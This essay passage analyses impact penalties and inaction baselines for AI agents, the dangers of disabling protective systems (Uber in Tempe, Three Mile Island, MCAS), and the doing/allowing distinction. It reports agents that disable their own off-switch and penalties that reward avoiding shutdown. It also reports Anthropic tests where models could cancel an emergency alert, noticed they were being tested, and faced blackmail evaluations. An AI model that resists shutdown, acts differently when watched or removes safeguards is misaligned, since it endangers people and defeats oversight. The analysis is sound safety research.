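Doubling every auxiliary reward would double this sum, so the designer divides it by a scale, usually the total value available after a no-op:

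Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op).

The agent then optimises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where R is the task reward. The penalty for the no-op is always zero, because the formula compares the no-op with itself.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid worlds. The possible side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 points if it caused the side effect, but the agent could not see this penalty. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random, so these contained no information about crates or vases. The agents still tended to complete their tasks without causing the side effects, even with as few as five random reward functions. This supports the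 idea that very different goals depend on many of the same things, though the worlds were tiny.

The version that learned without a model of its environment failed in the off-switch world. The agent had two steps to disable the switch before it was shut down. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent is on, and γ is 0.996, the value used in the experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Choosing the no-op now and disabling the switch at the next step is worth 249. The penalty therefore counts a change of only 1 point, although the real choice is between 250 points and being switched off. Simulating several steps of inaction fixes this, because the idle agent is shut down in the simulation.

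### When the weight is too high

In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. The agent gains 0.33 by finishing at the default weight of 0.67, but it would lose by finishing at any weight above 1. A penalty meant to discourage waste would then keep the agent from ever finishing, as in the ten-action task.

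Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that this works only if there is a usable range between an agent that does nothing and one that does harm. The range can be narrow. Suppose a careful way of doing a job earns 1 point and has an impact of 2, while a harmful shortcut earns 1.2 points and has an impact of 2.5. The agent idles if λ is above 0.5 and takes the shortcut if λ is below 0.4. A designer who starts at 0.9 and lowers λ in steps of 0.3 gets an idle agent at 0.6 and a harmful one at 0.3.

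Sometimes there may be no good weight for the penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would produce. If the weight is high, the agent leaves the plant idle, but if it is lower, the agent may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless oxygen.

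### A car that is already moving

The strongest reason to doubt inaction as a reference point is that it can be disastrous. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) noted in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that the inaction baseline is a problem when the default outcome is undesirable. Lindner and colleagues develop the point for tasks that need continuous control. If an agent is driving on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash, so a penalty for deviating from the outcome of inaction would penalise the agent for avoiding the crash.

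Suppose the car is approaching a bend. Four other goals, such as getting the passengers home and keeping the car in one piece, are each worth 10 if the agent steers and 0 if it doesn't. The task reward for steering is 1. If the penalty is the average absolute change in the four goals, multiplied by a weight λ, then it grows with the value that steering saves. Here the penalty is 10λ, so steering has a net reward of 1 − 10λ, while the no-op has a net reward of 0. If λ exceeds 0.1, the agent lets the car leave the road.

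Dividing by the scale makes this worse. If the no-op left each goal worth 0.1 instead of 0, the penalty would total 39.6 and the scale 0.4, so the scaled penalty would be 99. The agent would then stop steering if the penalty weight were above about 0.01.

A penalty that counts only losses does not have this effect. Steering makes nothing worse than the no-op would, so it incurs no penalty and the agent gets 1 point whatever the penalty's weight. But crashing isn't penalized either, because it is the reference outcome, so the agent's only incentive to steer is the task reward. Without that reward, steering and crashing would score the same. If the agent could get 1.5 points by answering a passenger's message instead of steering, it would answer the message and let the car crash. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about a car on a winding road, where the agent wouldn't be penalized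 even for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Starting the comparison earlier helps only if the car was parked at that earlier point. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving. If the agent had never acted, the car would have crashed within seconds, so the car is soon wrecked in the initial-inaction reference. A penalty on absolute change then penalizes the agent for every step in which the car is intact. After collecting its reward for the trip, the agent could reduce its penalty by wrecking the car, much as the agent in the vase example put the vase back on the belt.

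Penalizing only losses creates another problem, which is why Turner and colleagues also counted gains. Suppose an agent expects to be switched off if it does nothing. By hiding, it keeps options that it would otherwise have lost. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage hiding, but a penalty on change in either direction does. Krakovna and colleagues found this in an off-switch experiment with the initial-inaction reference, where agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch and agents penalized for any change left it alone. Steering the car and disabling the switch both preserve options that the no-op would destroy, so the formula can't encourage steering and discourage disabling the switch unless it includes information about which options people want preserved.

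Comparing outcomes with the present state, in which the car is intact, would give the agent a reason to steer. The four goals are already worth 10 each, so steering leaves those values unchanged, while the no-op incurs a penalty of 10λ. A reader suggested this comparison in a comment on Vika's post. TurnTrout liked the idea but replied that it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown, because being switched off would count as a large change from the present.

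The asteroid system has a further problem because attainable utility preservation measures the agent's own ability to pursue goals. In the same discussion, TurnTrout notes that such an agent would receive no penalty for breaking vases on the other side of the planet, because this has no effect on that ability. If the asteroid would destroy the agent along with the city, launching the interceptor counts as a huge impact. If the agent runs on a distant computer that the asteroid wouldn't affect, the penalty might not count the loss of the city at all. The penalty gives the agent no reason to launch in either case.

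### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test environment and similarly warned that the stepwise reference "may predispose agents to inaction precisely when safety demands that they act". Its example is a driving agent that concludes that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die on a grid. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing unwanted ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns unrelated to the task, and the researchers test whether the agent damages them. Some levels contain "spawners", which keep producing random yellow patterns. The researchers compare the final grid with the grid that would have resulted without the agent.

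They didn't train agents with the stepwise reference, so their warning about it is an argument, not an experimental result. Their agents instead lost λ reward for each cell that differed from its starting state. In levels without spawners, this penalty led agents to do less damage but also complete less of the task. When the task was removing patterns, raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced the damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.10, where 1 is the most the agent could do, and the share of the task completed from 0.76 to 0.53.

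The results were much worse in levels with spawners.

| Weight λ | Share of the removal task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow patterns are random, so even an agent that leaves them alone shows a change of about 0.1. At penalty weights of 0.5 and 1, the agents changed them almost completely. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty rewards an agent for destroying new patterns, since this brings the grid closer to its starting state, as in the sushi problem but on a larger scale. At a weight of 1.5, the agent does almost nothing and looks almost perfectly safe. It would look safe in any level, because SafeLife measures side effects against a world without the agent, and nothing in that world depends on the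 agent's work.

In another task, the agent only had to find the exit. A penalty with a weight of just 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% but didn't reduce the average damage (0.65, compared with 0.62 without the penalty). An agent that fails at its task may therefore still have done damage.

### Replacing the no-op

If the no-op is unsafe, a designer can compare the agent with a safer reference policy. Lindner and colleagues discuss one written by experts, which for the car might be to stay in the lane at a safe distance from other traffic. Steering around the bend would then incur no penalty, and letting go of the wheel would incur a penalty of 10λ, so even an agent with no task reward would steer. But writing such a policy takes a lot of work and isn't always possible. Lindner and colleagues call this an open problem that researchers have to solve before using impact penalties for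 continuous control. An expert policy also contains the experts' judgement of what is safe, so the measure no longer meets the first of Shah's three aims, independence from human values.

Another possible reference point is what a person would be expected to do. In the discussion under Vika's post, TurnTrout suggests a similar approach, training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent with it at each step. This works for the bend if the policy has learned to steer. But a penalty on absolute change also discourages the agent from doing better than the policy. If an ordinary driver would have saved three of the four goals, an agent that saves all four is penalized 2.5λ for the extra one. And if no person could calculate the interceptor's course in time, a person would be expected to miss the asteroid.

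Vika argues that the reference represents what happens by default, not a standard of good conduct, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. If someone dies while an agent is switched off, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot that nobody depends on, but harder to accept for an agent that has taken over from a driver, because the driver would have steered.

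Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI, has proposed a "Hippocratic principle", under which an AI shouldn't make things worse than an agent that always delegates to a person would. Delegating differs from a no-op because the person then acts. If an alert driver is ready to take over, an agent that does nothing through the bend does much worse than one that delegates, so it violates the principle.

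*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes one of Kosoy's earlier papers, in which at each step an AI either acts or delegates to a person, who chooses from the same set of actions. Kosoy assumes that the person avoids traps, which are mistakes that permanently limit how well anyone can do, and chooses the best action at least some of the time. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the person could take in that situation, and it delegates less as it learns. Kosoy proves that under these assumptions the AI avoids traps and approaches the best possible performance.

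Kosoy's comparison protects people only while someone is still able to do the agent's job. If the driver is asleep, delegating leads to the same crash as doing nothing, so an idle agent still meets the standard. The same is true of an electricity grid whose operators have all been dismissed.

The post's author also notes that proofs of this kind usually assume that one of the AI's hypotheses about the world is exactly true, which is impossible for a computer that is part of the world it models. Kosoy's work on "infra-Bayesianism" tries to relax this assumption by allowing hypotheses that describe only some aspects of the world. The author doubts that a proof of good performance can rule out dangerous behaviour indirectly. For an AI that plans how to improve its own understanding, the author thinks researchers would have to rule out such behaviour before they could prove that the AI performs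 well.

### Adjusting the weight during use

More recent work has made these penalties easier to apply to large AI systems. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. They also adjust the weight automatically after each step:

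new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the loss at that step, from 0 to 1, α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05, a full loss raises the weight by 0.95η and a step without loss lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 steps without loss cancel one full loss. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below α even if circumstances change unpredictably. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the measured loss rates closely matched the chosen values of α.

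This largely solves the problem of choosing a weight by hand, but the guarantee requires the agent to be safe when the weight is high enough. At that point the agent always chooses the baseline action, so the baseline action itself has to be safe. Overman and Bayati allow different baselines, including a no-op, deferring to someone else, and the action that scores lowest on a known measure of harm.

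With the no-op as baseline, the adjustment could make the car more dangerous. Suppose four overseers each score steering 10 points higher than the no-op. These differences sum to 40 in the penalty, so the agent steers only while λ is below 0.025. If λ is 0.02 and η is 0.01, an accident with an unrelated cause raises λ to 0.0295. At the next bend the agent chooses the no-op and crashes, which raises λ again and makes the agent even less likely to steer. If the baseline is instead handing the wheel to an alert driver, the same accident leads the agent to hand over at the next bend, and the driver steers.

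## Replacing or switching off a protective system

An impact penalty can accidentally leave a car unsteered. Pattern's comment is about people who directly make a system idle, either by replacing its reward function or by switching it off. Neither step endangers anyone with most machines, but either can be disastrous with a protective system, which has to keep working to prevent a harm.

Pattern's comment is only one sentence long, but we can expand it into an argument with four premises:

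1. The old system would have prevented a certain harm.
2. Its idle successor, or the same system switched off, will not prevent it.
3. Nothing else takes over in time.
4. The threat arrives.

If all four are true, people suffer a harm they would have escaped if the system had been left alone. If the harm is also large enough, replacing the system or switching it off was a catastrophic act.

The people who make the decision usually have only probabilities. Let p be the chance that the threat arrives, s the chance that the old system would stop it, and s′ the chance that the successor would. Let b be the chance that something else steps in when the system fails, and L the size of the harm. Replacing the system then raises the expected loss by

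p × (s − s′) × (1 − b) × L.

The first three factors correspond to the premises, and if any of them is zero, the replacement causes no loss. The formula treats b as fixed, but if people trust the new system and let their other defences lapse, b falls and the real loss is larger.

### Testing the premises

People can overestimate how well the old system would have worked. A system that has never faced its threat has no record of success, and it may not work at all. Disconnecting a smoke alarm with a flat battery, for example, makes nobody less safe. Even a good system may be useless in a particular emergency, so switching it off causes harm only if it would have worked against the threat that actually arrives.

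The second premise fails if the replacement changes nothing, as when someone gives the inaction reward to a trained network but never retrains it. The argument still works if the successor takes some actions, as long as it performs worse than the old system in the situation that matters.

The backup in the third premise is often a person, such as a crew member who can launch the rocket by hand. That person must know that the system has stopped and have enough time to act. If a crew needs three weeks to prepare a manual launch and the launch window closes in two weeks, the crew cannot serve as a backup.

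The fourth premise determines whether the harm happens, but not whether the decision was bad. Someone who disconnects the fire alarms in a full hotel has put the guests at risk even if no fire breaks out. A real possibility of a threat is enough to justify Pattern's phrase "could be a catastrophic act".

### How both claims can be true

TurnTrout's claim is about what an agent does under the inaction reward, while Pattern's is about what people do when they install it. Similarly, a pharmacist can truthfully call a dummy pill harmless because it has no active ingredient. But if a nurse secretly gives a patient dummy pills in place of heart medicine they need, the patient may die from the lack of medicine.

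TurnTrout describes a single smart AI acting on the world. Pattern adds an earlier machine that the AI would replace and operators who decide whether to replace it, and asks about the operators' decision.

This reconciliation works only if "non-catastrophic" describes the agent's behaviour and nobody treats it as permission to install the agent anywhere. A designer who reads TurnTrout's sentence as a reason to use the inaction reward whenever in doubt makes the same mistake as the nurse. Whether the operators do harm or only stop preventing it is a separate moral question that doesn't change the expected loss.

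### The asteroid case in numbers

Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an asteroid will destroy the city unless the system deflects it, and that the system succeeds 95% of the time. These numbers are made up to show how the risks compare.

A working system reduces the yearly chance of losing the city from 100 in a million to 5 in a million (0.0001 × 0.05), a reduction of 95 in a million for each year of protection.

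| What people do | Added chance of losing the city |
|---|---|
| Switch the system off for one ordinary day | About 1 in 3.8 million |
| Install an idle replacement and leave it for a century | About 1 in 105 |
| Switch the system off during a deflection, too late to restart it | 95 in 100 |

Shutting the system down during a deflection may take only a moment, but it is as bad as having an idle replacement for 10,000 years. The figure for a shutdown on an ordinary day is probably too high, because a launch window can last for weeks and the crew could switch the system back on the next morning.

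Switching the system off for a day can even make the city safer, if the crew uses the day for maintenance that raises the system's success rate by more than about 0.26 percentage points for the following year. Refusing ever to switch it off would therefore also be a mistake.

During a deflection, the system visibly does something, perhaps for the first time, so this is when operators are most likely to think that it has gone wrong. Shutdowns are therefore more likely to interrupt a deflection than if they happened on random days, in which case very few would. If there is a 10% chance that operators wrongly stop the system in the middle of a deflection, the city loses as much protection as it would if the system were off for a tenth of every year.

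The idle replacement is dangerous because nobody has a reason to notice it. The city has a 99% chance of not needing a deflection in a given century, and in that case a working system and an idle one have the same record. If the townspeople start out thinking it equally likely that their system works or is idle, a century without an impact should raise their probability that it works from 50% to only 50.2%. They would learn far more from a yearly practice launch. If the launch always revealed an idle system, the city would never go unprotected for more than a year, and the added risk would be at most a hundredth of the figure in the table.

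### The factory brakes in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own automated driving system in a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona. One evening the car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

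Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove, but shut off automatically whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

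Uber's own system could also brake, but within tighter limits. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or a very abrupt change in braking, the software suppressed its response for one second. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

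After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the system would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe.

The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, which made it hard to predict where she was going. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

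The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, and it suppressed emergency braking for a second. The car slowed a little during this time only because it was approaching a planned turn. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo simulated what its factory system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. In a track test, the British organisation Thatcham Research found that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

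This is good evidence for the first premise, but not proof. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the 17 successes out of 20 aren't a probability, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possibilities. Volvo's system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on.

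Uber relied on the operator as its backup. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one and given the second person's note-taking duties to the driver. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

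The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It did not mention the disabled factory brakes in that statement, but it concluded in its findings that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

The human backup was also weaker than it appeared. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A more reliable system can therefore have a less reliable human backup. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, which gave its operators many chances to grow complacent.

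Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the factory brakes switched on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars so that the two systems no longer interfered. It also gradually removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard to reduce the force of a crash, and put a second operator back in the car. The interference had been a genuine reason to disable the brakes, but Uber could have fixed it without giving up the protection.

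### The cooling water at Three Mile Island

Unlike Uber, which disabled the protection in Tempe long before anyone needed it, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania reduced their plant's protection while it was working. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to release excess pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

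The plant's emergency pumps started automatically and protected the reactor core by replacing the lost water. But the operators had been trained to maintain a certain water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. That level was rising, and they feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100.

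The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. This supports the first premise more strongly than the simulations do in the Tempe case. The operators were also supposed to be the backup, but they didn't know there was a leak. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, adds that the staff couldn't tell whether water still covered the core. The operators also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure fell, so the core lost a second source of cooling.

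Other barriers kept most of the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel inside the plant. The Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies reached the environment, compared with 7.5 million that remained in the reactor's cooling circuit and 10.6 million in the water of the containment building. The NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident as the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, but says it caused no deaths or injuries among workers or neighbours. The third premise was therefore true for the core but false for the public. If the goal was to protect the plant's owners from a loss of more than a billion dollars, reducing the flow was a disaster, but if it was to protect the town, reducing the flow was a serious mistake that other defences contained.

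An earlier incident shows how much the result depends on when people interfere. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they too were watching the pressurizer level. The incident had no serious consequences, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and about 20 minutes later someone stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

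An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same events at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated the incident, but neither told other plants what operators should do if it happened again. The mistake had done little damage, so the people who could have learned from it had less reason to treat it as urgent.

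### When the protective system is the danger

A protective system can also do harm by acting when there is no threat. Suppose the asteroid system sometimes launches by mistake, dropping a rocket on a town and doing a hundredth of the damage of an asteroid impact. With the numbers above, the system does more harm than good if false launches happen more often than about once every 105 years. People would then be safer keeping it off in ordinary times. They should still switch it on when astronomers confirm that an asteroid is coming, because a 95% chance of saving the city far outweighs the damage from a rocket.

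Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was a protective function that became dangerous. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and they tended to push its nose up further when the nose was already high. MCAS countered this by adjusting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Two sensors measured the angle of the oncoming air, and a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS. If the reading stayed high after the pilots had corrected the stabilizer with their electric switches, MCAS moved it again five seconds later.

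NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* uses preliminary accident reports to describe three flights with false high readings. On the first, a Lion Air flight, the aircraft repeatedly trimmed its nose down. The captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

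On the same aircraft's next flight, in October 2018, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements with their electric switches but didn't fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Switching off the automatic movements on the first flight hadn't harmed the passengers, because the nose wasn't too high and there was no threat for MCAS to prevent.

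Switching MCAS off wasn't always enough. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches after MCAS had already pushed the nose down. The stabilizer stayed in the wrong position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The switches had also disconnected the electric trim they could have used to correct it. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric corrections, which suggests that the crew had restored power to the stabilizer's motor. Five seconds later the stabilizer automatically moved nose-down again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

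Like Uber in Tempe, Boeing counted on people to take over. In its safety assessment, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise unwanted stabilizer movements and follow the right procedure. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the real flights, that reading also set off airspeed and altitude warnings and made the control column shake. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

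The operators at Three Mile Island and the Lion Air captain each had to decide whether to stop an automatic system that was doing something that looked wrong. Let H be the harm from stopping a correct action and W the harm from letting a mistaken one continue. Stopping the system has the lower expected harm only if the probability that it is making a mistake is greater than H/(H + W). If H is ten times W, people should intervene only if they are more than 91% sure that the system is wrong. If the ratio is reversed, a 10% suspicion is enough.

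The captain also tested his diagnosis by restoring power to the motor. The problem returned within moments, and he cut the power again. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such quick check because they couldn't see whether water still covered the core. Switching off a protective system is therefore much less risky if people can reverse it and see its effect before serious harm occurs.

### AI models that could cancel an alert

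An AI system with access to safety equipment could also remove the protection. Anthropic tested this possibility in 2025 with what Fortune (2025) describes as a deliberately extreme scenario, in which AI models had the chance to kill a company executive by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived", so the test is weak evidence about how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

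Results from newer models don't settle the question. Software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, which says that Anthropic withheld the full results for a set of scenarios that included attempted murder because the model often said it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to a real emergency. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the company's misalignment evaluation, but it explains that this means the model never engaged in blackmail, so a model with a perfect score might still cancel an alert.

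An agent that optimised the inaction reward would leave the alert alone. That would save the executive if the alert went out automatically, but not if the agent had to send it.

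## Whether removing a safeguard is an act or an omission

Cancelling an emergency alert and failing to send one can lead to the same death, but many people would call the first a killing and the second a failure to save. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and those who think it matters usually hold that doing harm is harder to justify. The idea that an idle agent is safe owes a lot to this distinction, because an agent that only ever chooses the no-op seems able to allow harm but not to do it. Installing such an agent is harder to classify. An engineer who replaces a working asteroid defence with an idle one has clearly acted, but has arguably only allowed the harm, because the asteroid destroys the city.

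### Doing harm by standing still

The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't always match the distinction between moving and staying still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives examples in both directions. An actor who fails to turn up seems to spoil the performance rather than merely let it go wrong. A donor who phones a lawyer to cancel payments to a starving child has acted, but arguably only lets the child die. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest, and she suffocates because he stays where he is.

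Bennett proposed a test that counts the ways someone could have behaved. If most of them would have avoided the harm, the person does harm, and otherwise the person allows it. The test is easy to apply to a machine with a fixed list of commands. If an asteroid-defense system has 1,000 commands, including the no-op, and only the launch command prevents the impact, a system that idles allows the impact. But suppose a reactor pump stops unless its control program sends some signal every minute. Any command except the no-op keeps the pump running, so by Bennett's test a program that idles does harm.

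Warren Quinn thought this answer was wrong. In his example, a man who stays completely still lets dust settle on an electric circuit, which sets off a bomb and kills someone. Any movement would prevent this, yet most people would say that he only allows the death. The result of counting also depends on how the designer divides up the options, a problem Thorstad raised about power-seeking. If the asteroid system had 2,000 launch commands for slightly different angles and 999 other commands, the same idle system would count as doing harm under Bennett's test.

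The distinction can also seem to favour inaction more broadly. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost anything people do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently be as passive as they can, which Mogensen and MacAskill regard as a problem for the distinction. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. By her standard, people can go about their ordinary lives, but switching off a working asteroid defence still needs a strong justification because it raises the risk for everyone the system protects.

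### McMahan's account of withdrawing protection

When someone removes a protection, philosophers call it a "safety net" case, after the example of a person who pulls a net from under someone falling. Jeff McMahan proposes a test for these cases in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, removing a protection merely allows harm if the person removing it also provided it, and it either needs more effort from them to continue or isn't yet working. In every other case, removing it is doing harm.

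For example, a client learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of the client's income to save lives in a distant village. The client phones to stop the payment. The money is his and hasn't helped anyone yet, so he lets the villagers die but doesn't kill them. In another case, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves his own net to catch five other people, he only lets the jumper die. The net is already in place when he moves it, so "operative" must mean something like having caught someone. McMahan also allows people to act as a team, so a second firefighter who moved the net would also only let the jumper die.

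The test gives the following results for the asteroid defence.

Under the test, a saboteur who switches off a defence that other people built does harm rather than allowing it, because the saboteur didn't provide the defence. But an employee who switches it off on the builder's instructions acts on the builder's behalf, so the employee, like the builder, only allows harm. The saboteur would therefore count as killing and the employee would not, even if they pressed the same switch with the same result.

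A defence that stops its own work usually allows harm rather than causing it. For example, a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid by pushing it steadily for six months. If we treat the spacecraft as the agent that provides the protection, shutting off its engine in the third month withdraws help that still needs its effort. A spacecraft that never launches withdraws nothing and is an ordinary case of failing to help.

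A builder who withdraws protection also allows harm, rather than doing it, in most circumstances. Before the defence meets an asteroid, it isn't yet working, like a net that hasn't caught anyone, so a builder who demolishes it then only allows harm. The same is true while the spacecraft is pushing an asteroid, because the protection still depends on the builder's fuel and crew. The builder does harm only if the protection is both working and self-sustaining, for example if the builder tears off a reflective sail that the spacecraft has attached to the asteroid and that sunlight would push for years.

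The result for the builder is too lenient when people have come to rely on the defence. Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to accept than killing partly because the victim loses only what the agent's help would have provided. But the town that gave up watching the sky might otherwise have deflected the asteroid itself, so it loses more than the builder's help if the builder withdraws without warning.

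Installing a successor that never acts can be a killing, even though the successor itself only lets people die. The engineer who installs it does harm if the installation removes a working defence that others provided. If the old defence had already broken down, the engineer removes nothing and has merely failed to help. But if the engineer also tells the town that the new system works, and people stop watching the sky as a result, the engineer has removed the protection the townspeople themselves provided, which also seems to count as doing harm.

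### Foot, Woollard and the view that only outcomes matter

Philippa Foot reached more lenient verdicts by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. She held that a person does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to it or failing to put one there. On this account, even a saboteur who switches off the asteroid defence only allows the impact, because the asteroid was already on its way.

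Samuel Rickless defends verdicts of this kind by arguing that malice distorts our judgement. The enemy's wish for the jumper's death leads us to say that the enemy kills the jumper, but if a passer-by moved the same net to save five people, we would say the passer-by let one person die. An operator's choice to switch off the asteroid defence would likewise look more like a decision about whom to help if a hospital urgently needed the power.

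| Case | McMahan | Foot | Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator switches off a defence that others built | Doing, unless the operator acts for the builder | Allowing | Doing |
| The defence stops its own work | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| The builder switches off the builder's own defence | Allowing, unless it is working and self-sustaining | Allowing | Doing |
| An engineer replaces a working defence with an idle one | Doing, if others provided the old one | Allowing | Doing |

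Quinn differs from Foot because he asks whether the person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and flipping a switch is an action. Fiona Woollard instead asks whose protection it was, and holds that the absence of a barrier can be part of the harmful sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim. If a builder has sold the defence to the city and then switches it off, the builder might still count as the provider under McMahan's test, but under Woollard's, switching off the city's property is doing harm. Her answer seems better here, since someone who sells a smoke alarm has no special right to remove it later.

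Other philosophers put barrier removal in a category of its own. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people should give up more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. On this view, the saboteur and the hospital's helper need not both count as doing harm or both as allowing it.

Consequentialists, who judge choices by their outcomes, think the classification doesn't matter in itself. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argues that letting someone die is just as bad as killing. He also has a well-known pair of cases in which one man drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another, who planned to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expects us to find the second man no better than the first. On this view, the operator, the builder and the engineer should each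 consider only how much their choice adds to the expected loss. The earlier formula for degrees of catastrophe treats them the same way.

McMahan takes this position seriously. He defends the distinction against some objections, but also suggests that the intuitions behind it may be less well grounded than one could wish. At the end of his article, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die, and doubts that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life that would be lost.

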